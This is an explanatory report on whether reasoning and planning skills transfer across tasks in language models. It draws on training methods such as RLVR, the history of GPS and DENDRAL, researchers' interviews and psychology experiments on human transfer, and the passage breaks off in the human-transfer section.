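# Is reasoning a general skill? Transfer of planning and reasoning across tasks in AI models

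## What would it mean for reasoning to be a general skill?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text one fragment at a time, after training on very large collections of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. From 2024 onwards, several developers trained such models to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and their scores in competition mathematics and programming rose steeply. But most people want help with other things. Researchers disagree about whether a model that has learned to reason well about equations also reasons better about contracts, diagnoses or delivery routes, partly because they mean different things by the question.

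On one view, reasoning is a single ability that a model can learn in one subject and use in all of them. On the opposite view, "reasoning" is a collective name for many separate abilities, each of which needs its own training. Intermediate views are also possible. For example, an ability might transfer from algebra to programming but not to other subjects.

### A package, a truck and a plan

Reasoning here means reaching a conclusion through intermediate steps that depend on one another. Planning is reasoning whose conclusion is a course of action. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) defines planning as finding a sequence of actions that turns an initial state into a goal state, and gives the example of a truck delivering a package to London.

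A very small version of that problem has one truck, one package and two cities. The truck is in Paris or London, and the package is in Paris, in London or inside the truck, so there are six possible states. The possible actions are loading, unloading and driving to the other city. Loading requires the truck and the package to be in the same place, and a loaded package no longer counts as being at that place. Unloading requires the package to be in the truck. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) gives these rules in plain English for a larger version with aeroplanes. If the truck and the package both start in Paris and the goal is to have the package in London, the plan is to load, drive and unload.

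*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) defines a planning task as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a starting state s₀, a set of goal states G, and a function γ that gives the state resulting from each action in each state. Where the rules forbid an action, γ has no value. A plan is executable if the rules allow every action when its turn comes, and valid if it also ends in a goal state. "Drive, load, unload" is not executable, because after the drive the truck is in London and the package is still in Paris. "Load, drive" is executable but not valid, because the package is still in the truck at the end. A simple program can check both properties by stepping through the actions, without judging how sensible the plan sounds.

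Six states are few enough to draw by hand. With one truck, five cities and ten packages, there are 5 × 6¹⁰ states, or about 302 million, and trying every possibility soon becomes impractical as the problem grows. A solver needs some way to identify promising actions and predict what they will rule out later.

The same description fits much other work. A mathematician starts from premises and tries to reach a theorem using only the moves that logic permits. A programmer tries to meet a specification within the rules of a language. But much reasoning fits the description badly. A lawyer reading an ambiguous clause has no list of permitted moves and no agreed test for whether the goal has been reached. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, call this kind of reasoning unstructured, meaning that it follows no fixed sequence of logical operations and requires background knowledge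 and interpretive judgement.

### Three claims under one name

Planning deliveries and writing proofs fit the same description, but they may depend on different abilities. Calling reasoning a general skill can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The usefulness claim is that many tasks require reasoning or planning. One can support it by examining what the tasks involve. The correlation claim is that models that do well at one kind of reasoning tend to do well at other kinds. One can support it by comparing scores across a population of models. The transfer claim is that training a model on one kind of task improves that same model at another kind. This is a causal claim, so the natural evidence is an experiment.

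An invented example shows how the correlation claim can hold while the transfer claim fails. The figures are shares of problems solved.

| | Mathematics | Delivery planning |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 30% |
| Model B | 80% | 70% |
| Model A after extra training in mathematics | 60% | 30% |

Model B beats model A at both tasks. Suppose that B's developer could afford to train it on large amounts of mathematics and planning, while A's developer could afford little of either. If we added fifty more models from rich and poor developers, the mathematics and planning scores would still be correlated, because both depend on the developer's budget. Yet when A's developer adds only mathematics training, the mathematics score rises by 20 points and the planning score doesn't change. This doesn't affect the usefulness claim, since planning remains just as valuable to A's users.

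Conversely, mathematics training might improve planning in every model, but scores on the two might still not correlate across models because some companies specialise in mathematics and others in planning.

A related distinction comes from Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*. They separate "generality", which is simply a model's average performance over a wide range of tasks, from "realism", the assumption that some hidden property of the model explains that performance. In their notation a realist holds that model M has a hidden ability I(M), and that its score on a task t is g_t(I(M)), where g_t is a function that turns the general ability into success at that particular task. Dhar and colleagues argue that evaluation needs only generality and can do without the hidden property. That is an argument about how to assess models, and it leaves open whether such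 a property exists. (Where test scores rise and fall together, statisticians speak of a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation.)

Even a realist should not assume that training will transfer. Training in mathematics could raise I(M), which would improve performance on every task that draws on it. It could also leave I(M) unchanged and change only g for mathematics, by teaching the model the subject's conventions and standard tricks. Either change would raise scores on a mathematics test, so the test could not distinguish between them.

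Hu and colleagues first compared 18 publicly available models with their versions from before the last round of training. The models' developers had used different training methods and often mixed several subjects, so a gain in law, for example, could have had many causes. For their second study, they therefore trained three copies of one small model with identical settings, each on 40,000 problems from a single area (mathematics, programming, or knowledge-heavy subjects). If the copies differ on a test, the training data is the likely reason.

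### The vocabulary of transfer

The word "transfer" comes from educational psychology. *Transfer of Learning* (Perkins and Salomon, 1992) uses it for cases where learning in one context enhances or undermines a related performance in another. For AI models, transfer similarly means a change in performance on one kind of task caused by training on another. The model is trained on the source domain and tested on a different one, the target domain. Transfer is positive if the target score rises, zero if it stays the same, and negative if it falls.

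How well reasoning transfers between two domains depends on which one the model is trained on. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training on data from any of four domains raised a model's accuracy in mathematics, but its scores on logic problems and puzzles hardly changed unless it was trained on logic problems and puzzles. Researchers therefore often present results as a transfer matrix, a table with a row for each source domain, a column for each target domain and the change in score in each cell. A single average over the whole table, similar to the transfer index some studies compute, can hide large differences between cells.

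Training a model on a new task can weaken its older abilities, because the model stores everything it has learned in one set of numerical parameters, and the training changes parameters that those abilities also depend on. Researchers usually call this kind of negative transfer forgetting. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate worked solutions to mathematics problems, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, dropped from 69.2 to 42.3.

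Near transfer is transfer to tasks that closely resemble the training tasks, and far transfer is transfer to tasks that resemble them little. *Cognitive Training*, an article on attempts to raise people's general mental ability through practice, gives algebra helping with geometry as an example of near transfer and algebra helping with Chinese as an example of far transfer. The article acknowledges that the definition is qualitative, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two tasks. A model trained on problems with one truck shows near transfer if it can then solve problems with three trucks, and far transfer if it gets better at diagnosing patients. Many cases lie between these, and authors classify them differently.

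The distinction between in-domain and out-of-domain tests is cruder and more practical. A test is in-domain if the training data covered its subject, and out-of-domain if not. One of the models in the first study by Hu and colleagues, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, had its final training on mathematics only, so four mathematics tests counted as in-domain and tests in law, medicine and programming counted as out-of-domain. Out-of-domain subjects can still differ in how close they are to the training data. Programming, like mathematics, relies on exact, rule-bound steps, so a gain there is arguably nearer transfer than a gain in law would be.

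### How a language model learns

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Each time, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document this unusually fully in *Olmo 3*, because they released their data and intermediate models along with the finished ones. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from web pages and academic papers, and then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, programming and general knowledge. These later tokens deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning. A model can therefore have been trained on many examples of reasoning before anyone starts to train it specifically to reason.

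In this report, "base model" means the model as it stood before the training being studied. It may already have had training beyond pretraining. The base model that Hu and colleagues copied three times, for example, had already learned from the written solutions of a stronger reasoning model. An out-of-domain subject is therefore one that is absent from the added training, though the model may have seen it earlier.

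Two methods of further training dominate the research on transfer. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate written example solutions, token by token. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own solutions, an automatic check marks each one, and training makes successful attempts more probable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the check as a program that returns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise; training aims to maximise the expected reward across all the problems. On the delivery problem, SFT would train the model to reproduce "load, drive, unload". Under RLVR, the model might write "drive, load, unload" and score 0, then write "load, drive, unload" and score 1. It would also score 1 if it added a drive to London and back before loading,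 unless the check penalised detours. Huan and colleagues compared the two methods on the same mathematics problems. For SFT, they had a larger model write solutions and kept those with correct answers, while for RLVR they supplied only the correct answers.

A model's output involves chance, so the model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@1 is the share of problems solved in one attempt, and Pass@N is the share solved at least once in N attempts. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then at least one of N independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines Pass@N as the average of this probability over all problems in a test set. Pass@N can be much higher than Pass@1. Codex, an early code-writing model introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained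 on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model has a 50% chance of solving one and a 2% chance of solving the other. Its Pass@1 is 26%, but its Pass@100 is about 93%, because a hundred attempts will usually include at least one success on the harder problem. If training raises the chance of solving the easier problem to 90% and lowers the chance on the harder one to zero, Pass@1 rises to 45% while Pass@100 falls to 50%. The model is now more reliable on the easier problem but can no longer solve the harder one. Whether this counts as better reasoning depends on the question being asked, and Pass@1 alone is not enough to distinguish a new ability from more reliable use of an old one.

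A high Pass@N can reflect lucky guesses, since the model gets many attempts at each problem. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest school-level problems their base model had solved. They found at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 problems, which suggests that guessing was not the main explanation there. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in programming, because a wrong program rarely passes a whole set of tests.

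### What turns on the answer

Mathematics has become a popular testing ground largely because it is convenient. Huan and colleagues point out that its problems are well-posed and that the answer is often a single number or expression that a computer can check. Code is also easy to check by running tests. RLVR depends on such checks, so it is easiest to apply to mathematics and programming. It is much harder to write a program that marks a legal opinion or a treatment plan right or wrong.

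If training in mathematics and code, where answers can be checked, also improves reasoning in distant fields such as law and medicine, developers can concentrate on mathematics and code. If it helps only in closely related fields, somebody has to collect suitable problems for each remaining field and find a way to mark the answers, which would be slow and expensive. Hu and colleagues note that many reasoning tasks are scarce or missing in existing training collections.

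A correlation between performance in mathematics and in legal work is enough to forecast whether this year's gains in one will be followed by gains in the other next year, as long as whatever produces the correlation stays in place. If the cause is that developers train on every subject at once, the forecast will fail when they stop, and only transfer would give it a firmer basis.

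## Why expect planning and reasoning to help with most tasks?

Long before language models existed, researchers argued over whether skill at reasoning in one subject would transfer to others. They argued mostly from what different problems have in common, what is easy to learn, and what people can do. These arguments cannot replace experiments, but they explain why people disagree so much about what experiments will show.

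### The same moves in different subjects

The simplest argument is that people solve hard problems in similar ways across subjects. A mathematician, a programmer and a dispatcher all split a large goal into smaller ones, try possibilities, check the results and go back when an approach fails. A model that learns to do this well in one subject should therefore do it well in the others.

| | Proving a theorem | Fixing a bug | Scheduling deliveries |
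|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a subgoal | Prove a lemma from which the theorem follows | Find the smallest input that triggers the fault | Get every package for the north onto one truck |
| Searching | Try induction, then contradiction | Suspect each recent change in turn | Try different orders of stops |
| Checking | Confirm that each line follows from earlier ones | Run the tests | Compare arrival times with the deadlines |
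| Backtracking | Drop the lemma after finding a counterexample | Undo a change that fixed nothing | Remove a stop that makes a later one late |

The same planning and reasoning steps seem to recur across tasks, and models do learn them. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, writes that models trained with RLVR on mathematics and code puzzles learn to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth until they figure things out (quoted in Willison, 2025). He calls this spontaneous, though pretraining text already contains many examples of people doing the same.

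The other premise, that a model which makes a move well in one subject will make it well in another, is less certain. In backtracking, for example, recognising that an approach is hopeless is much harder than telling someone to abandon it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed this problem in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He used the term "value function" for an estimate, made partway through a task, of how well it is going. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong without having to finish the game.

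But that estimate rests on knowing what chess pieces are worth, which won't help a dispatcher notice that the third stop has made the ninth impossible. The habit of pausing to assess progress might transfer even if the judgement does not. How much a model gains would then depend on whether it lacked the habit or the judgement.

### A program built to be general

In AI, this dispute began with the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that Newell and Simon wrote with J. C. Shaw and presented in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958). Its method, means-ends analysis, finds a difference between the present state and the goal, then looks for an action that reduces it. If the rules don't yet allow that action, making it possible becomes a subgoal, which the program handles in the same way.

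In the delivery problem from the previous section, the package is in Paris and should be in London, so the first difference to remove is its location. Driving the truck would move the package only if it were inside, so getting it into the truck becomes a subgoal, which loading achieves. Driving to London then removes the difference in location. The package is still in the truck, and unloading the package removes that last difference.

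The same loop can prove statements in logic. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces a trace in which the program has reached "(if not P, then Q) and R" and must turn it into "(Q or P) and R". It first tries a rule that doesn't fit the left-hand part. Making the rule fit would mean removing a difference no easier than the original one, so the program rejects that subgoal and backs up. It then applies another rule to rewrite "if not P, then Q" as "P or Q", and swaps P and Q to reach the goal.

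Nothing in the loop is specific to logic or to trucks. In their 1969 book, *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*, George Ernst and Newell applied the program to eleven kinds of task, including symbolic integration and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The loop stayed the same throughout, but for each kind of task a person had to write down how to describe a state, which actions existed, and which actions reduced which differences.

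Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, concluded that expert performance comes mainly from knowledge of the subject and that the method of inference matters much less. This became known as the "knowledge is power hypothesis" (LittleSis). Feigenbaum had helped to build DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from the output of a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules up and weighs the pieces. DENDRAL generated candidate structures and tested them against the data, which is a simple form of search. A large body of chemical rules made the search practical by excluding most candidates early. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) drew on several such systems that had reached expert level in scientific and medical inference.

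GPS and DENDRAL both combined a search method with knowledge of a subject, so the dispute was about which of the two limited what a program could do. For programs written by hand, the results favored Feigenbaum's view that it was knowledge. GPS never got beyond small puzzles, while DENDRAL did useful chemistry but could not have handled another subject, such as medical diagnosis.

The dispute is different for language models because pretraining already gives them a good deal of knowledge of chemistry, law and medicine. If a model has the knowledge but uses it badly, a better general method could help in many subjects at once. Karpathy made a related point to Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025). At OpenAI he had worked on a project to train a program from scratch to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The program almost never received a reward, so it had almost nothing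 to learn from. Developers now start with a language model when they train such agents, and he thinks the earlier attempt failed because it lacked what pretraining provides.

### When one procedure is cheaper than many

Another argument is that training pushes a model to reduce its errors across all its tasks using limited capacity. If one reusable procedure takes up less of that capacity than a separate procedure for each task, training on enough tasks should favour the reusable one. The model could then also use it on tasks outside the training data.

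Whether the reusable procedure uses less capacity depends on the number of tasks and how much capacity each procedure needs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a special procedure uses 10 units of capacity per task, while a general one uses 200 units once and then 2 units per task to adapt. With 10 tasks, the special procedures use 100 units and the general one uses 220. With 100 tasks, the special procedures use 1,000 units and the general one uses 400. More generally, if a special procedure uses s units per task, and the general one uses G units once and a units per task, then the general one uses less capacity when the number of tasks exceeds G / (s − a), which is 25 in this example.

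So a model trained on a narrow range of problems is unlikely to learn anything general, even if a general procedure exists. Feigenbaum's view also fits the formula. If adapting the general procedure to a subject takes nearly as much effort as learning that subject from scratch, s − a is close to zero, and the general procedure is hardly ever worth learning. If adaptation took 9 units, the model would need more than 200 tasks to make the general procedure worthwhile.

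Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, expects reinforcement learning to generalise as developers extend it from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, he told Patel in February 2026 that earlier language models had followed the same course. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow collection of literary text, and its skill at predicting that text did not carry over well to other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of web pages and generalised better. Amodei recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a rough form of linear regression, although that exact exercise was not in its training data.

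The comparison is suggestive, but GPT-2 was also more than ten times the size of GPT-1, so the broader data can't explain all of the improvement. Predicting text also uses the same measure of success for every kind of text, whereas reinforcement learning needs a new one for each kind of work.

Models may also have so much capacity that they have little need to economise on it. Karpathy told Patel that a model can recite a random string of characters after training on it once or twice, which no person could do. He thinks poor memory helps people because it forces them to look for general patterns, whereas models can rely on what they have memorised.

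Karpathy gave an example from nanochat, a small chatbot program he had just written. Nanochat runs on several processors at once, and he had written his own code to synchronize them. The coding models he tried kept recommending the standard software component for this instead, apparently because nearly all the code in their training data uses it. One anecdote about the models of autumn 2025 doesn't establish how common the problem is, but it illustrates how a model can rely on memorized solutions instead of a general method for reasoning about unusual programs.

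Karpathy would like researchers to find a way to remove most of a model's memorised knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core", the part that contains its strategies for solving problems. He guessed that a very good core might fit into a billion parameters, while the largest models have around a trillion. He said it would still need some basic knowledge, because it couldn't think if it had to look everything up. If someone isolated such a core and it worked across many subjects, that would be strong evidence that reasoning is a general skill.

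### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

In 1996, David Wolpert published a well-known mathematical result about learning from examples. If every possible rule for assigning outputs to inputs counts equally, then all learning algorithms have the same average error on inputs they have not seen. Wolpert and William Macready published a version for search and optimisation in 1997. These results seem at first to rule out a general learner.

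Suppose, for example, that a learner sees the answers to two yes-or-no questions and must guess the answer to a third. There are eight possible sets of answers. If the first two answers are "yes, yes", the third could be "yes" or "no", so any guess is right for one set and wrong for the other. The same is true for the other three combinations of the first two answers. Every learner, however sophisticated, is therefore right on exactly four of the eight sets.

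A similar result holds for search. If every way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates is weighted equally, then any two methods that never examine the same candidate twice will do equally well on average once they have examined the same number of candidates, so a method that backtracks cleverly will do no better on average than one that picks at random.

Both results depend on the equal weighting. A hundred yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰⁰ possible answer sheets. Fewer than 2⁹⁰ of these, or less than one in a thousand, can be described in under 90 binary digits. Almost all the sheets are close to patternless, like a record of coin tosses, and nobody wants a model to learn those. The tasks people care about come from a world with stable objects, causes that precede their effects, and shared languages. A learner biased toward such regularities can do better than average on these tasks,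 but it does worse on the patternless ones.

The theorems do establish that a method can be general only over tasks that have something in common. Algebra, contract law and delivery planning may or may not share enough for training in one to help with the others. That depends on the subjects and the learner, and an average over all possible tasks can't settle it.

### The human precedent

People prove theorems, design bridges and write software, all of which are too recent for evolution to have selected for them. These activities must therefore rely on abilities that evolved for other purposes, so it is at least possible for abilities to carry over to very different subjects.

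Sutskever made a version of this argument to Patel, granting that evolution may explain why people learn some things quickly. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but already has excellent vision, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and coding reliably, and he argued that because these domains are recent, the likely explanation is a better way of learning in general. He allowed that human neurons might do more computation than researchers think, which would make this ability harder to copy.

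The precedent shows that such a mind can exist, but not that present training methods produce one. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), Karpathy says he thinks it is a mistake to view models as a kind of animal, because evolution shaped human brains for the survival of a tribe, while developers train models to imitate text, collect rewards in mathematics puzzles and win users' approval.

The argument may also support a conclusion about learning more than one about reasoning. A person can become an engineer or a lawyer, but each takes years of study, and a good engineer still has to study law to become a good lawyer. People may have evolved a general ability to learn, which each person uses to acquire separate skills. In that case, practicing engineering might do little to improve legal reasoning, even in people. Psychologists have tested this kind of transfer directly with students.

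Culture further complicates the inference. A seventeen-year-old can learn calculus in a year partly because other people spent centuries developing it and organising it for teaching. Some of what looks like a powerful general ability in one person therefore comes from methods that earlier generations worked out and passed on.

### A compact core or a large stock of content

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had a long public dispute over how much of a mind's capability comes from general ability and how much from accumulated content. In their 2008 exchanges, Hanson argued that minds and economies become more capable mostly by accumulating many specific methods, facts and tools, and that single insights into how a mind should work contribute little. Yudkowsky pointed to the difference between humans and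 chimpanzees. Their brains have much the same design, and evolution had little time to add a separate module for each thing that only humans can do, such as building rockets. He inferred that a fairly compact set of improvements made all of these activities possible.

Both accounts fit the fact that humans, but not chimpanzees, went to the Moon. Humans also acquired language and the ability to pass on what they learned, so a modest change in the brain could have had large effects by letting knowledge accumulate. The comparison supports a compact core only to the extent that culture can't explain the difference.

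In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo expected Yudkowsky to claim that a system which memorises patterns must undergo a sharp change in its internal procedures before it can reason reliably about unfamiliar domains. Yudkowsky commented that models like GPT might not reach human depth just by overlapping more patterns. He thinks humans generalise as well as they do from fewer, deeper patterns. In a later conversation with Ngo, he conceded that GPT-3's abilities were some evidence for a rival view, which he associated with Amodei.

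The disagreement affects how to interpret experiments. If generality builds up gradually as patterns overlap, transfer should increase steadily with the breadth of training, and experiments on small models are a reasonable guide to large ones. If generality arrives through a sharp change, a small model might show almost no transfer and a later one a great deal. The sharp-change view is also hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that the change has not happened yet.

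In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), Ngo distinguishes systems that developers train separately for each task from systems that use skills learned elsewhere to do new tasks with little or no specific training. He expects the first approach to work well where data is plentiful and feedback is quick. Running a company offers neither, because decisions take years to play out and no developer could let a model fail at it a million times. Ngo concludes that AI will do such work well only by generalising. This is a good argument that transfer would be valuable and that developers have a strong reason to seek it. It is a weaker argument that they will achieve it, because AI may remain unable to do tasks that require generalisation.

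In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler describes how AI could become broadly capable without any single general system. He imagines a large collection of AI services, each for a limited task, including some that develop new services. When someone needs a new skill, the collection produces a system that has it. The collection can do almost anything, though no component needs to transfer what it has learned to a distant subject. If new services become fast and cheap to build, it hardly matters to the user whether a skill transferred or was trained separately. Transfer matters much more where data is scarce, as in Ngo's example.

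### What researchers say about reinforcement learning

Since 2025 the argument has centred on RLVR and similar training. Developers now pay for large numbers of environments, or simulated tasks that are marked automatically, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. Experts on this training disagree about what models learn from it.

Amodei is the most confident. He told Patel that building environments has the same aim as broad pretraining, which is to cover enough ground that the model generalises without being taught every skill individually. He also said, "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't," but he gave no measurements, and his company has a commercial interest in the claim. He had some doubt about tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. If progress falls short, he expects many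 gains to spread from checkable work to other tasks, but not to all of them.

Patel replied that this emphasis on checkable tasks suggested a lack of faith in generalisation, since people get good at both checkable and uncheckable tasks. Amodei answered that he is almost certain about the uncheckable tasks because he already sees gains spreading to them.

Sutskever is much less impressed, and told Patel that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student but more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then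 generate more. On this account, a high score after so much practice is poor evidence of general ability.

He also suggested that developers, without quite intending to, choose environments that resemble the tests they will report results on. A model could then improve on many tests with little transfer between them, and still disappoint people who use it for other work. He gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second.

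Karpathy objects to the training signal. He told Patel that "reinforcement learning is terrible", though he added that earlier methods were much worse. Because training rewards a successful attempt as a whole, it also reinforces any mistakes the model made and recovered from. Some of this noise should average out over many problems, since steps that help appear more often in successful attempts. But tricks that work only on competition problems also appear in successful attempts, so the reward alone doesn't favor methods that would work elsewhere over these tricks.

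In *2025 LLM Year in Review* Karpathy describes the result as "jagged", with abilities that "spike" in the vicinity of subjects where answers can be checked. He was still describing models this way in a talk in April 2026, according to Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. His example was a model that is extremely good at code and mathematics but gives bad advice on whether to walk 50 metres to a car wash. (The car has to come too.)

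Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, points out that people don't rehearse every piece of software they might ever need. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, training them in advance on browsers and spreadsheets is pointless. If they won't, human-level AI is not close. He takes AI companies' continued spending on such training as a sign that the companies expect models to keep generalising poorly.

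Patel considers the reply that it is more efficient to teach a common skill once, during training, than to have every copy of the model learn it separately for each customer. He accepts this for tools such as browsers but thinks most jobs depend on skills particular to one workplace. At a dinner he attended, a biologist described examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that one could easily train a model for that. Patel argues that an employer wouldn't want to pay for a new round of training for each such task, and that a human employee doesn't need one.

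The spending alone doesn't show which of them is right. A company would buy many environments whether it believed that each teaches only one skill or, like Amodei, that a model begins to generalise only after training on a wide variety. Amodei's view implies that as the variety of environments grows, models should also improve at tasks that none of the environments resemble, while Patel's implies that most of the improvement will be on tasks similar to those developers paid for. Testing this requires knowing what a model was trained on, which the leading companies mostly don't disclose.

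### Useful everywhere, learned separately

The arguments for a general skill most strongly support the claim that planning and reasoning are useful in most tasks. They support transfer only if we also assume that what a model learns in one subject takes a form it can use in another.

The further premise fails for vocabulary. Learning a thousand French words teaches almost no Japanese, even though speaking any language requires vocabulary and people who know many languages may score well on vocabulary tests in all of them.

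A model might learn to check its work in a narrow way or a more general one. If it was trained on equations, it might learn to substitute its answer back into the equation and see whether the two sides match. That habit is useful in algebra but not in reviewing a contract, which has no equation to substitute into. Or the model might learn to look for an independent way to test any conclusion before stating it, which would help a lawyer as much as a mathematician.

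## Does practice at one kind of reasoning help people with others?

For much of the nineteenth century, European and American schools taught Latin and geometry to pupils who would never use either. Defenders of this curriculum believed that the mind has general powers, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and that difficult study strengthens them much as exercise strengthens a muscle. This doctrine, usually called formal discipline, predicts far transfer. For example, a pupil who has worked through Euclid should later argue a legal case better than one who hasn't, even though the case involves no geometry.

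### Identical elements

In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), Thorndike and Woodworth tested such claims by measuring one ability, training a different one, and then measuring the first again. In one experiment, people practised marking every word that contained both e and s, and were tested on similar marking tasks before and after.

In the main experiment of the first paper in the series, six people practised estimating the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres, and learned the true area after each guess. When they later judged areas without this feedback, all but one had improved more on shapes like those they had practised than on other shapes.

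Even neighbouring sizes sometimes seemed to need separate learning. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres, but 3.1 for areas of 42. With only ten guesses at each size, a single gap like this could be luck, so Thorndike and Woodworth calculated how many large gaps to expect by chance. Four of the six sets of data had too many large gaps to be explained by chance.

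They concluded that practice at one activity probably helps with another only where the two share "identical elements". Someone who has learned what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can compare a triangle with it. Someone who discovers that they always guess too low can correct for this with any shape, as the one exception in the experiment seems to have done. They also warned that a correlation between two abilities doesn't show that one improves the other, because some people may have been born better at both.

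The theory is better at explaining failures than at predicting successes. An element can be as narrow as the look of one rectangle or as broad as a habit of correcting for one's own bias, and the theory gives no way to identify in advance which elements two tasks share. If a general method of reasoning counts as an element, the theory is compatible even with far transfer. The experiments measured only how well people did the second task. As Thorndike and Woodworth acknowledged, training might leave performance on another task unchanged and still help people learn that task faster.

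### A fortress and a tumour

People can fail to notice that two problems share a method. Gick and Holyoak (1980) studied this in *Analogical Problem Solving*, using a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they are strong enough only where they meet, at the tumour.

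Gick and Holyoak had some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road will explode under a large force but not under a small group, so he sends small groups down different roads to arrive at the same time. Of the 47 students who read this story and were told it might help, 76% found at least part of the converging-rays solution, compared with 8% of the 50 students who read no story.

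In a later experiment, participants memorised the fortress story and two unrelated ones for what appeared to be a memory test, then tried to solve the tumour problem. Of the 12 who got a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 found the solution. Only 3 of the 15 without a hint did, and two of those three gave incomplete answers and reported that they had not considered using the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well, so most people without a hint knew the method but didn't see that it applied.

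These groups were small, and the size of the effect varies. Of 17 participants who had read only the fortress story, 41% found the solution without a hint, and the total rose to 76% after one. According to Pedone (2001), about 10% of people typically find the solution with no story, 30% find it with a story, and roughly another 50% find it after a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that people did significantly better with a hint.

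People tested without a hint can therefore seem to have learned nothing they can use elsewhere. But if they are given a hint, the test can't show whether they would have used what they learned without one, as they would have to outside a laboratory.

People can also carry over a method that doesn't work. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, participants had to invent their own plan for the general. Of the 24 who suggested sending groups one after another down a single road, 10 went on to suggest spreading the rays out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. That idea fails because the healthy tissue around the tumour would still receive as much radiation as the tumour itself.

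### Rules that people do carry over

The psychologist Richard Nisbett thought people could learn some abstract rules well enough to apply them widely. In 1986 he, Geoffrey Fong and David Krantz published experiments on the law of large numbers, the principle that a large sample is a more reliable guide than a small one. After a short lesson, people used the principle more often to explain everyday events, such as a disappointing second visit to a restaurant after one excellent meal. Worked examples of one type of problem helped people about as much with other types as with the type they had studied.

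People who have just had a lesson on sampling may guess that the researchers want to hear about sampling. To avoid this, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett telephoned students from a statistics course at home, some at the start of the term and others at the end, and pretended to be running a survey about sport. One question asked why the best new baseball player of the year usually does less well in his second season. A statistical answer is that an outstanding first season probably involved some luck, which is unlikely to recur. Students called at the end of the term gave this kind of answer more often.

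The benefit narrows with time. In 1991 Fong and Nisbett taught people the same principle with examples from either sport or ability testing. Immediately afterwards, people applied it equally well to both subjects. Two weeks later they did better on the subject of their examples, but they still outperformed people with no training on the other one.

Longer courses of study also improved some kinds of reasoning but not others. Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Nisbett reported in 1988 that graduate training in psychology and medicine improved students' statistical reasoning about everyday problems. Psychology, medical and law students all improved at reasoning with "if" statements. Chemistry students improved at neither. This suggests that students learn the kinds of rules their subject makes them use, and can then apply those rules outside it. If difficult study strengthened the mind in general,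 chemistry should have helped too.

### What counts as far

Detterman (1993) is much more sceptical, arguing that people rarely transfer what they learn from one situation to another. He gives professors as an example, describing them as people trying to make one significant transfer.

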